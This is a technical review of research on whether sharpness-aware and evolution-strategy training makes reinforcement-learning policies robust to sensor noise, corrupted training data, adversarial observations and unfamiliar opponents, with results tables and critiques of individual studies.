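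On Ant, SHAC's return dropped steeply at a noise strength of around 0.05. SHAC-ASAM avoided that drop and stayed above PPO up to about 0.15. It also outperformed SHAC on Humanoid and under changes in friction. Under those friction changes, it roughly matched PPO on Humanoid. Training SHAC-ASAM took 2,460 seconds on Ant, compared with 1,436 for SHAC, and 8,373 seconds on Humanoid, compared with 4,400.

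Policies trained with a larger radius had lower returns without noise but lost less as noise increased, so skill cannot explain their stability as it might explain SAM+PPO's. But a larger radius also slowed learning, and Bochem and colleagues gave every radius the same number of samples, so the more stable policies were also less fully trained. A policy that has not yet learned to run fast may be less affected by noise for that reason alone. Policies with a larger radius improved with further training, which would allow a comparison at equal returns, but Bochem and colleagues do not report one. They also don't measure flatness, so their claim that flatness explains the improvement is an inference from the training method.

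### Fewer falls during training

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) used a sharpness-aware method for safe exploration, which aims to avoid accidents while the agent is still learning. It examined how sharpness-aware updates change behaviour, but its tests didn't disturb the finished policies.

SHAPO differs from SAM in how it measures distance. SAM limits the length of the perturbation ε, whereas SHAPO limits how much the perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities:

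½ εᵀFε ≤ δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. A weight that barely affects the actions can move a long way under this limit, and a sensitive one can move only a little.

Mani and colleagues work out what this does to an update for a single state and a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1. With δ = 0.005 and an action three standard deviations from the mean, SHAPO's gradient is about 30% larger than the ordinary one if the action turned out badly, and about 24% smaller if it turned out well. The policy therefore learns more from rare mistakes than from rare successes, which makes it cautious. At δ = 0.0001, the value that most often worked best in their experiments, the same formula gives a difference of only about 4% in each direction.

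This is a more specific account of why SAM might protect against action noise. In this simple model the parameters are the mean action, so perturbing the parameters is the same as perturbing the action. A policy that has learned to avoid actions that occasionally end in a fall should also fall less often when noise perturbs its actions.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four safe-learning algorithms and trained each with five seeds. Two tasks involved steering a robot past hazards, with training lasting 10 million steps. In the other two, Ant and Walker2d, each fall counted as a failure and training lasted 5 million steps. SHAPO improved safety, return or both on every task. It improved the worst outcomes as well as the average, lowering the 95th percentile of cost per episode on Ant and the 80th percentile on Walker2d. It lengthened one training run from 85 to 100 minutes.

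Limiting the change in action probabilities worked consistently better than limiting the length of the perturbation, as SAM does. Applying SHAPO only to the policy network made exploration safer, while applying SAM only to the critic raised the return without making exploration safer.

Mani and colleagues also added SHAPO to plain PPO, which is the closest thing to a replication of Lee and Yoon's undisturbed results. It gave substantial gains on Ant and Walker2d but little on HalfCheetah. They attribute the difference to falling, which ends an episode for Ant and Walker2d, whereas HalfCheetah has no such failure for a cautious policy to avoid. Lee and Yoon, however, found the largest undisturbed gain on HalfCheetah and the smallest on Walker2d. The two methods perturb the parameters differently, so this is not a failed replication, but it is a reason for another group to repeat the HalfCheetah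 result. The explanation based on falls does fit Lee and Yoon's mass tests, where SAM helped HalfCheetah least.

### A setting where SAM did not help

Most of the later work applies SAM to other problems and doesn't repeat the original experiments. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) applies it to training on corrupted data, and *Task Specific Sharpness Aware O-RAN Resource Management using Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to managing radio networks.

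The clearest negative result comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to shop on WebShop. They compared ordinary training with a version of SAM that perturbs the channels in the feed-forward layers, with three seeds each. SAM made performance collapse at the perturbation size they used for the other methods, so they reduced the size until training was stable. The table shows the intact model's success rate and the share of that rate it retained after each kind of damage.

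| | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, intact model | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Kept under Gaussian noise | 32.9% | 29.1% |
| Kept with 5% of channels dropped at random | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Kept with 40% of individual weights pruned | 73.7% | 56.5% |
| Kept with 6-bit weights | 79.3% | 66.8% |

The differences are not large compared with the variation between seeds, but they all go the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that SAM disrupts training because it pushes the model in the direction where it is most sensitive, and a single wrong action early in a long task can ruin the rest of the task. Their own method instead adds less noise to the more sensitive channels. It reached a success rate of 60.0%, and kept 50.2% of that rate under Gaussian noise and 92.8% with 6-bit weights.

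SAM failed to make these policies tolerate changes in their parameters, so this result does not contradict the idea that flat policies tolerate changes in their task. Training with SAM does not guarantee a flat policy, so an experiment that uses SAM to study flatness also has to measure flatness. Lee and Yoon did this, but Bochem and colleagues did not.

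## Training for parameter stability, then corrupting the observations

Such and colleagues gave Atari agents noisy observations, and Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues did the same with controllers for chaotic systems, but neither group trained explicitly for flatness. Lee and Yoon trained for flatness but did not corrupt the observations. The remaining experiment is to reward parameter robustness during training and then corrupt the observations.

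### A penalty on unstable parameters

In *Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2020) ran a small version of that experiment. Li penalised policies whose return varied when their parameters changed slightly, hypothesising that more stable policies would also be more robust to noisy observations.

The task was CartPole, with a maximum return of 200. The policy had four parameters, one weight for each sensor reading (the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole). It multiplied each reading by its weight, added the results, and moved the cart right if the sum was positive and left if it was negative. Three algorithms searched for good weights. The first was random search, a close relative of ES. The second, the cross-entropy method, samples policies from a Gaussian distribution and refits it to the best ones. The third, the genetic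 algorithm, mixes the weights of two parents and adds mutations.

Instead of the plain return R, the algorithms maximised

R − α₁σ₁ − α₂σ₂,

where σ₁ is the spread of returns over repeated episodes and σ₂ is the spread over slightly perturbed copies of the policy. Li compared no penalty with a weight of 0.5 on either term alone and 0.25 on both. The test added fresh Gaussian noise to the readings at four levels, from 0 to 1. At level 1, the noise on each sensor was as large as the normal variation in that reading under a random agent.

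The penalties made little difference when the sensors were clean. With noisy sensors, they sometimes gave the cross-entropy method higher or steadier returns, but random search and the genetic algorithm did worse than with no penalty. The genetic algorithm's returns were relatively low at every noise level when the penalty covered only parameter instability, which is the version closest to the 2018 question. Li suspects that the penalties make agents too cautious and obscure the true reward.

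Training on noisy observations worked better. The table shows the genetic algorithm's return as a share of its return with clean sensors in both training and testing.

| Noise in training | Test noise 0 | Test noise 0.25 | Test noise 0.5 | Test noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

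The benefit also carried over between noise levels. Policies trained at level 0.5 did almost as well at level 1 as policies trained at level 1, and no policy lost performance on clean sensors.

The penalty's failure is harder to interpret, partly because of the policy's form. Only the sign of the weighted sum matters, so multiplying all four weights by 10 changes none of the actions, with or without sensor noise. But larger weights make the policy less sensitive to parameter perturbations, so the search can reduce the penalty just by increasing the weights. This is the same weight-size problem as in the Humanoid experiment. None of Li's three algorithms keeps the length of the weight vector constant.

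The policy also has no bias, and the exact equivalence between sensor errors and parameter changes depends on first-layer biases. Without one, the two kinds of noise have different effects near balance. If all four readings halve, a given change in the weights flips the same actions as before, but a given amount of sensor noise flips more of them. A policy that keeps the pole very close to upright is therefore more exposed to sensor noise, and perturbing its weights would not reveal this.

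The penalty itself may also be miscalculated. Li calls σ₁ and σ₂ standard deviations, but the printed formulas give variances. Suppose half the perturbed copies return 200 and the other half 100, for an average of 150. With a weight of 0.5, penalizing the standard deviation (50) lowers the score to 125, but penalizing the variance (2,500) lowers it to −1,100. Under the variance penalty, a policy that drops the pole after ten steps every time would score higher. If the code follows the printed formulas, this alone could explain the excessive caution.

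Li trained each version with three random seeds. Three algorithms, three penalties and three non-zero noise levels give 27 comparisons with the unpenalised version. If the penalties had no effect, all three penalised runs would still beat all three unpenalised runs in one comparison out of 20, so chance alone should produce about one such win and one such loss among the 27. The occasional successes of the cross-entropy method are therefore weak evidence, and the failures of the other two algorithms aren't much stronger.

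Even without a penalty, random search favours weights whose perturbed copies do well on average, much as ES does. But among Li's policies trained on clean sensors, the genetic algorithm had the highest average return at all three non-zero noise levels, although its results became less consistent as the noise grew. This is mild evidence that averaging over perturbed copies does not protect against sensor noise, at least in a policy this small.

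### Learned weight noise against an attacker

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, worked with full-sized networks and adversarial changes to the image. They compared ordinary DQN agents with NoisyNet agents, whose weights have the form

w = μ + sε,

where ε is random noise that the agent keeps redrawing, and training adjusts both the average weight μ and the noise scale s. They trained two agents of each kind on each of three Atari games.

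The attack used a gradient to choose how to change each pixel, by at most 1/255 of its range. The attacker had full knowledge of the agent's network in the white-box version. In the black-box version, the attacker trained a replica and computed the changes on that, because an image that fools one network often fools another. The NoisyNet agents lost less than the ordinary ones under both attacks in all three games, and substantially less under the black-box attack.

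Behzadan and Munir offer two explanations. Weight noise may have led to a solution that generalises better, which is close to the flatness hypothesis, or the randomness may only have made the attacker's calculation inaccurate. The second explanation could hold even if the agent is still just as sensitive to its input. Suppose an agent prefers one action whenever w·x is positive, and the attacker sees the weights (0.5, −0.5). Lowering the first input by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reduces w·x by 0.1. If the agent redraws its weights as (0.5, 0.5) before acting, the same attack leaves w·x unchanged, but an attack of the same size computed for the new weights would still reduce it by 0.1.

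Fixing the weights at μ during play could separate the explanations, because it removes the randomness but keeps the solution. Adding random weight noise to an ordinary DQN agent during play would test the randomness without the solution. Behzadan and Munir ran neither test and did not measure flatness. They favour the randomness explanation for the black-box results, which is reasonable given how clear the advantage was there.

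NoisyNet also may not produce flat solutions. ES imposes weight noise of a fixed size, whereas NoisyNet can learn to shrink s wherever noise hurts performance. Its noise also applies only to the fully connected layers, while an altered image enters through the convolutional layers. Because NoisyNet replaces the usual random exploratory moves, its agents learn from different experience and may play better for that reason.

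In another experiment, the attacker altered the images during training to teach the agent a policy the attacker had chosen. The ordinary agents got steadily worse in all three games. The NoisyNet agents held up much better, and on Assault they were almost unaffected. This protection is useful, but it applies to the learning process rather than to a finished policy.

### Corrupted records, working sensors

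Xu and Chen (2025) also studied learning from bad data in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They used SAM in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without trying actions itself. They corrupted 30% of the records for three simulated robots.

Learning from corrupted training data is a different problem from acting on noisy observations at test time. Suppose three in ten temperatures in a thermostat's training log are wrong but its thermometer works. The best policy is then the one it would have learned from a correct log, and the task is to avoid learning from the errors. If the log is correct but the thermometer is unreliable in use, the best policy may itself be different, for example because it is now better to wait for a second reading before turning on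 the heating. A policy could solve the first problem perfectly and still overreact to noise in the thermometer's readings.

For random observation corruption, Xu and Chen shifted each recorded sensor value by up to one standard deviation. For adversarial corruption, they chose the shifts to minimise the value that a previously trained agent assigned to the situation. Mixed corruption also affected actions and rewards. They tested two offline algorithms, IQL and its more robust variant RIQL, with three seeds each. The table averages their normalised scores over the three robots.

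| Corruption of the training data | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, observations | 34.7 | 46.1 | 33.5 | 39.3 |
| Random, mixed | 34.2 | 42.7 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Adversarial, observations | 31.1 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial, mixed | 13.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

SAM raised seven of the eight averages and 20 of the 24 individual scores, so the paper's statement that SAM helped in every environment and setting is too strong. Most of IQL's gain under adversarial mixed corruption came from Hopper, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28 across seeds. Xu and Chen also varied the SAM radius from 0.1 to 1.0 across robots and corruption modes. If they chose these radii using the same scores, the gains are somewhat inflated.

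More importantly, they applied SAM only to the value function, a separate network that estimates how good a situation is. The value function guides training but doesn't choose actions afterwards, so flattening its loss is not the same as making the policy robust to changes in the policy's parameters. On HalfCheetah with RIQL and random observation corruption, applying SAM to the value function raised the score from 26.0 to an average of 29.0 over four radii. Applying it only to the policy network lowered the score to 22.9, with results below the baseline at every radius. Mani and colleagues found the reverse for safe exploration, where perturbing the policy network reduced accidents, so which network to flatten evidently depends on the problem.

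Xu and Chen also plotted the return around one pair of HalfCheetah policies, and the surface was smoother with SAM. Flattening the value function might therefore flatten the return indirectly, but one pair of plots is weak evidence.

### New scenes and instructions

In 2026, two groups applied SAM to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their tests changed the model's inputs, but mostly the instruction.

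Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on a small set of demonstrations and then gave it a new instruction in a familiar scene. After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot often ignores the new instruction and repeats the movement it learned for that scene. On one simulated benchmark, SAM raised the success rate from 35.6% to 42.2%. Success on the training tasks was almost the same with and without SAM, so greater skill is less likely to explain the improvement here than in Lee and Yoon's experiments.

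Zhang and Bisk also measured sharpness for six fine-tuning methods. The two that used SAM had the lowest sharpness and the highest success rates on that benchmark. However, averaging the weights over the course of training reduced sharpness by about a third but also slightly lowered the success rate, to 34.6%, compared with the same training without averaging.

On a real robot, SAM raised average success from 13.8% to 36.3% over five tasks. Three of the tasks changed the observations by changing the background, but every task also came with a new instruction, so it is impossible to tell how much SAM helped with the background. A new background is also a lasting change, unlike sensor noise, which varies from moment to moment.

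In *Decodable Targets but Incorrect Actions* (2026), An and Ha trained a robot to put three coloured cubes in a box in five of the six possible orders, then tested it on the sixth. In simulation, the policy trained with SAM succeeded in 81% of attempts at the sixth order and the policy trained ordinarily in 65%, while both did about equally well on the familiar orders. An and Ha gave ordinary training twice as many updates to offset SAM's extra gradient computations, a control that many SAM studies lack. But they trained only one simulated policy per method, so the difference might not appear again in a second run.

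Both studies support the broader idea that flatness helps a policy handle unfamiliar inputs. But misreading a sensor and ignoring an instruction are different failures, because a robot that ignores instructions needs to become more sensitive to part of its input, while one with noisy sensors usually needs to become less sensitive.

*RobustVLA* (2025) tested a model of this type under five kinds of observation perturbation, as well as action noise. Its training method penalises the Jacobian of the policy with respect to its input, which reduces sensitivity to observations directly instead of relying on flatness in the weights to do so. The paper attributes part of the model's resistance to corrupted observations to this penalty.

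### Training on the corruption itself

One simple way to make a policy tolerate noisy sensors is to add sensor noise during training. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) did this with PPO on CartPole and a highway-driving simulator, using five seeds. On the highway, the return of ordinary PPO fell from about 30 to about 10 at the highest noise level, while PPO trained with noise kept a return of more than 18.

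Rodić also gave PPO a memory of past readings without adding noise in training. On CartPole with clean sensors, this version earned 229 fewer points than ordinary PPO, but at the highest noise level it earned 132 more. Memory lets an agent compare successive readings and average out some of the error, which a policy that sees only the latest reading can't do, even if it sits in a very flat region of parameter space.

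Adversarial errors are much harder to train against. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could construct in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. The table gives the average return with clean sensors, with random noise, and under the most damaging of several attacks.

| Task | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: random | Ordinary: worst | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: random | Adversarial: worst |
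|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2923 | 79 | 2101 | 2058 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 4628 | 336 | 2095 | 1815 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 4463 | −213 | 1412 | 1363 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 5329 | −3107 | 1709 | 2026 | 1648 |

Random noise reduced the ordinary policies' return by at most 12%, but the worst attack reduced it by at least 93%. These policies would therefore have seemed robust in a test that used only mild random noise. Adversarial training did protect against attacks, but it lowered the clean return by between 32% and 72%, and the ordinary policies still earned more than the adversarially trained ones under random noise on all four tasks.

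Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the loss in performance to the shape of the training landscape. A very strong attacker creates many points where learning stalls at a policy that is robust but performs poorly, and they got better results by moderating the attacker. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which an overly strong attack can make the task unsolvable and the agent learns little from an overly weak one.

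The main alternative is to penalise the policy for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that plain adversarial training was ineffective on many tasks, but that this kind of penalty made three algorithms, including PPO and DQN, considerably more robust. It also improved performance without an attacker in several environments. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) write in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties have become a standard defence.

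When a designer can describe the sensor errors in advance, the evidence for these direct methods is much stronger than the evidence for flatness. SAM's main potential advantage is that it doesn't need such a description. Li's CartPole policies coped with stronger noise than they had trained on, but that noise was still Gaussian. None of these experiments compared flat policies with noise-trained ones on a kind of sensor error that was new to both, so we don't know which would do better when a sensor freezes or drifts.

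## New opponents in self-play and coevolution

Lehman and colleagues also speculated about new opponents, but there is far less evidence on these than on domain noise. Researchers have often tested trained agents against unfamiliar opponents, and some have trained agents with weight noise in competitive games, but they have rarely measured how well the same agents tolerate changes to their own weights. Their experiments mostly show what makes an agent hard to beat, which helps in judging whether flatness could have the same effect.

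### An opponent as part of the dynamics

If an opponent never changes its strategy, the player can treat it as part of how the game responds to actions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, use this fact to turn a two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the game moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b) when the player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b. If the opponent chooses b with probability q(b | s), the player faces the transition probabilities

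P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

A new opponent has a different q, which gives a different P. To the player, this is a dynamics change, just like a heavier torso. (If the opponent remembers earlier moves, its memory has to count as part of the state.)

How much return can a policy lose if the new opponent plays almost exactly like the old one? Let d be the total variation distance between the two opponents' action probabilities in the state where they differ most. If one opponent goes left 50% of the time in that state and the other 51%, and both otherwise go right, d is 0.01. Assume rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the opponent's action only through the states it leads to.

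The standard answer comes from the simulation lemma, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves by adding up one-step errors. Swapping the opponents changes the probabilities of the next state by at most d. The future return from any state is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so each step contributes an error of at most d/(1 − γ). Discounting these errors and adding them over the whole episode gives

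lost return ≤ γ·d / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the bound is 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing even for an opponent that differs in one choice out of a hundred.

The true worst case is about half as bad. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight version of the lemma, in which the loss grows less than proportionally with the error. For the case here, a short argument is enough. You can pair up games against the two opponents so that they stay identical until the opponents first choose differently. The first t moves then match with probability at least (1 − d)^t, and each step after a mismatch costs at most 1. The total loss is therefore at most

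1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)),

which is 100 − 50.25, or about 50.

A game can be this sensitive to a change of opponent. For example, a robot might earn 1 point per step while it stands on a platform and nothing after it falls off. If the old opponent never pushes it and the new one has a 1% chance of pushing it off at each step, the robot's discounted return drops from 100 to about 50. The loss is guaranteed to be no more than 1 point only if the opponents differ in at most about one choice in ten thousand. Real opponents usually differ far more. If two deterministic players choose different actions in even one state, d is 1, and the theory guarantees only the first reward.

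The platform example is a worst case, and in most games small changes in actions do less damage. Weight noise that changed 1% of a policy's own actions could in theory do similar damage, yet flat policies lose little performance. But flatness measures only how much performance drops when the policy's own actions change, and the drop may be much larger when the opponent's actions change.

### Noise in the player and noise in the opponent

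Let u(θ, φ) be the average score of a player with parameters θ against an opponent with parameters φ. A test of parameter robustness changes only θ and a test against new opponents changes only φ, so the result of one does not generally determine the result of the other.

They are linked exactly in one special case. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss, so that

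u(θ, θ + ε) = −u(θ + ε, θ).

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's score against a perturbed copy of itself is minus the copy's score against the original. The same games therefore measure both the policy's tolerance to weight noise and its performance against slightly unfamiliar opponents. If perturbed copies win 48 of 100 games against the original, the policy tolerates weight noise well in that matchup, and the original wins the other 52 games against these unfamiliar opponents.

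But the link does not favour robust policies, because the most fragile policies do best against perturbed copies of themselves. If weight noise ruins a policy, for example, the original might win 98 of 100 games against its perturbed copies. A policy loses to a nearby copy only if the perturbation improved the copy.

In self-play, ES usually perturbs only the learner, so each perturbed copy plays the unperturbed parent. To prepare the learner for perturbed opponents as well, the algorithm has to add independent noise to both sides and score each game as

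u(θ + σε, φ + σε′),

where φ is a frozen copy of θ. Averaging over ε rewards flat regions, as in the single-player case, while averaging over ε′ rewards doing well against a whole neighbourhood of opponents. The frozen copy matters because if both sides moved together, the average score in a symmetric zero-sum game would be zero for every θ.

Adding noise to both sides makes the learner's opponents play worse. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a robot trained in self-play with sensor noise and simulated losses of puck tracking. The designers applied these disturbances only to the learner, to make training harder.

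Even with noise on both sides, the learner plays against only opponents whose parameters are close to its own. A new opponent may come from a different training run and have completely different weights, or it may not be a neural network at all.

### Opponents trained to beat one policy

Gleave and colleagues studied adversarial policies, which are new opponents trained specifically to beat one fixed policy. The policies they attacked came from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), where simulated robots trained in self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. Training against only the latest version of an opponent had let one side get too far ahead, so the robots trained against random older versions instead, which made their policies more robust.

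Gleave and colleagues used four games. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout, and the other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots called Ants. They trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. The adversary could play any number of games against the victim but had no access to its weights.

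In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal opponent. The adversary never stood up or touched the runner. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over. In *Kick and Defend*, the adversary also never stood up, and it beat the typical victim more often than the normal opponents did.

An adversary that falls over in sumo loses immediately, so the humanoid adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less often than the best normal opponent did. Adversaries did much worse in sumo between Ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling only 15 of the numbers that the victim observes, compared with 24 for humanoids, but an Ant is probably also harder to topple than a humanoid.

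To find out whether the victims were reacting to what they saw, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position. The victim kept the same weights but always received a typical starting position in place of the real one. These are the opponents' win rates in *You Shall Not Pass*:

| | Victim sees the opponent | Opponent's position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

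When the victim could not see its opponent's position, it played worse against a normal opponent but became nearly unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by showing the victim observations that make it act badly, and is otherwise a very weak player.

Unfamiliar observations alone were not enough to beat the victims. An opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and sumo, but 30% to 50% in *Kick and Defend*. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the victim's network activity during normal games. Under this model, the activity was least likely in games against the adversary, but only slightly more likely in games against the random opponent. The adversary must have found particular unfamiliar observations that the victim handles badly. Robustness to random opponents is therefore weak evidence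 of robustness to adversarial ones, just as robustness to small random sensor errors is weak evidence of robustness to the worst attack.

Gleave and colleagues did not perturb the victims' weights, so we don't know whether the weaker victims were also sharper. The algebra of the first layer suggests that flatness would help little here. The adversary's unusual posture acts like a shift in the victim's first-layer biases, and flatness protects only against small shifts that last a whole episode. This shift can be large, and it probably changes from step to step, since the victim's internal activity varied more over time against the adversary than against a normal opponent.

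The obvious defence is to train the victim further against its adversary. In *You Shall Not Pass*, this reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the victim forgot how to play against normal opponents. Including normal opponents in the retraining mostly prevented the forgetting. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained victims, these won at least as often as the first adversary had. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, a weakness that retraining had not removed.

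Later work found that much stronger players can also have serious weaknesses against unusual opponents. Researchers trained adversaries that reliably beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional, even though amateurs can beat those adversaries. Retraining Go programs against such attacks made them harder to exploit, but new attacks still succeeded.

### Training against many opponents

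A policy trained against only one opponent can learn habits that work only against that opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, the robot can't know which wind to expect and has to walk carefully.

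The experiments used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, with adversaries that added disturbances to the robot's actions. Policies trained against a single adversary were highly exploitable by new ones. Training against a population made the policies more robust to new adversaries, and also to changes in mass and friction that none of the adversaries could produce.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured how much training against a population of opponents helps in two-player games. They trained one main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Then they froze the agent and counted how many timesteps a new adversary needed to beat it. For each setting, they trained five agents and attacked each with three adversaries.

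In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million timesteps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average. Training agents against a population of 80 opponents almost doubled the training an adversary needed to beat them. But this defence used 81 times as much training as self-play, because every opponent trained for as many timesteps as the main agent.

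The advantage also depends on when you stop the attack. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' average performance declined after about 20 million timesteps, so later in the attack the self-play agents looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave think that training an adversary against self-play agents may just be less stable. The self-play agents also varied widely in how hard they were to exploit. Czempin and Gleave did not perturb the agents' weights, so we don't know whether the ones that were harder to exploit were also flatter.

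Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the target. No adversary could exploit the self-play agents until Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each player send its opponent one of 50 meaningless tokens per step. The tokens affect neither the physics nor the rewards, so an ideal player would ignore them. An adversary playing the informed side then earned almost twice the normal return. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using up to 16 gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows.

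The variety of training opponents can matter as much as their number. The air-hockey robot's designers expected that a policy trained only against the organizers' baseline agent would work only against that agent, and their experiments confirmed this. They instead used a pool that included aggressive, defensive and balanced opponents.

Self-play scores can hide this kind of specialisation. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), Singh trained PPO agents on a simple competitive game. During self-play, their win rate against a random player collapsed, but their win rate against each other did not reveal the drop. Mixing random opponents into training prevented the collapse. An earlier agent had won only 26.8% of its games against a random player after 84,000 episodes, which Singh attributed partly to implementation mistakes such as badly scaled rewards.

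Adversarial training is harder to apply in cooperative games. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, point out that an adversary can minimise its partner's reward by refusing to cooperate. The partner learns nothing from this, because no policy would do well. They therefore allow only adversaries whose behaviour would be a best response to some possible partner. In ordinary cooperative self-play, by contrast, each agent avoids exposing its partner's flaws, and the resulting agents cope badly with new partners.

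### Coevolution and forgotten strategies

Coevolving agents often forget how to beat old opponents. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, describe a robot that learns to avoid a collision by going left. When its opponent starts going left too, the robot learns to go right and loses the ability to go left. If the opponent then switches to the right, the robot has to relearn its old strategy. Populations can cycle like this indefinitely, always beating their current opponents without improving overall. A common remedy is a "hall of fame", a collection of past champions that new agents also have to face.

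Klijn and Eiben (2021) used this idea in *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* to train large networks with ES and a genetic algorithm on eight two-player Atari games. ES tested each perturbed copy against its unperturbed parent, and the genetic algorithm tested each mutant against the three latest champions. Both perturbed only the agent they were scoring, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 for ES and 0.005 for the genetic algorithm.

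The final test was 250 games against a player that chose its actions at random. Neither algorithm had trained against this player. The table gives the average scores, along with published results for Ape-X DQN, a gradient-based method. The last column shows the score of one random player against another.

| Game | ES | Genetic algorithm | Ape-X DQN | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 6.9 | −20.2 | 22.5 | −3.6 |
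| Pong | 17.6 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Joust | 5,362 | 4,910 | 3,846 | 3,951 |
| Space War | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Combat Plane | 2.5 | 1.8 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Combat Tank | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Boxing | 0.7 | 1.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Basketball Pong | 0.0 | 2.1 | about 1.0 | 0.0 |

ES scored higher than the genetic algorithm in five of the eight games. The largest difference was in Tennis, where the genetic algorithm's agent lost heavily to a player pressing buttons at random, even though selection had favoured agents that did well against recent champions. If ES policies are generally flatter, the overall difference is in the direction expected from the 2018 speculation.

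This is weak support, however. Klijn and Eiben did not measure parameter robustness, and ES can't be assumed to have provided it, since it did not stand out under weight noise in the single-player games of *An Atari Model Zoo*. The two algorithms also differed in their opponents and in the number of generations, about 500 for ES and 160 for the genetic algorithm. A random player mainly tests basic competence, because it can't set a trap or exploit a habit.

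Klijn and Eiben found that agents often got stuck in stalemates during training. In Pong, both players sometimes held their paddles at the same height while the ball bounced between them forever. In Boxing and Combat Tank, neither player moved, so neither lost points. Such a stalemate can be a flat region, because slightly different weights give the same score of zero, but it would prepare an agent poorly for an opponent that attacks. Klijn and Eiben escaped most of the stalemates by increasing the noise, though ES remained stuck in Boxing and Combat Tank.

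### Opponents from other generations and other runs

A rising score in coevolution can mean that an agent has improved or that its opponents have become worse. Researchers therefore test agents against opponents from earlier and later generations. Later opponents are especially useful because the agent cannot have met them in training.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated robots as predators and prey for 150,000 generations. Their algorithm trained ten agents at a time against ten opponents selected from a population of 80. After 100 generations, it tested the agents against all 80 and discarded those that had improved only against the ten they trained with, so the other opponents served as a validation set.

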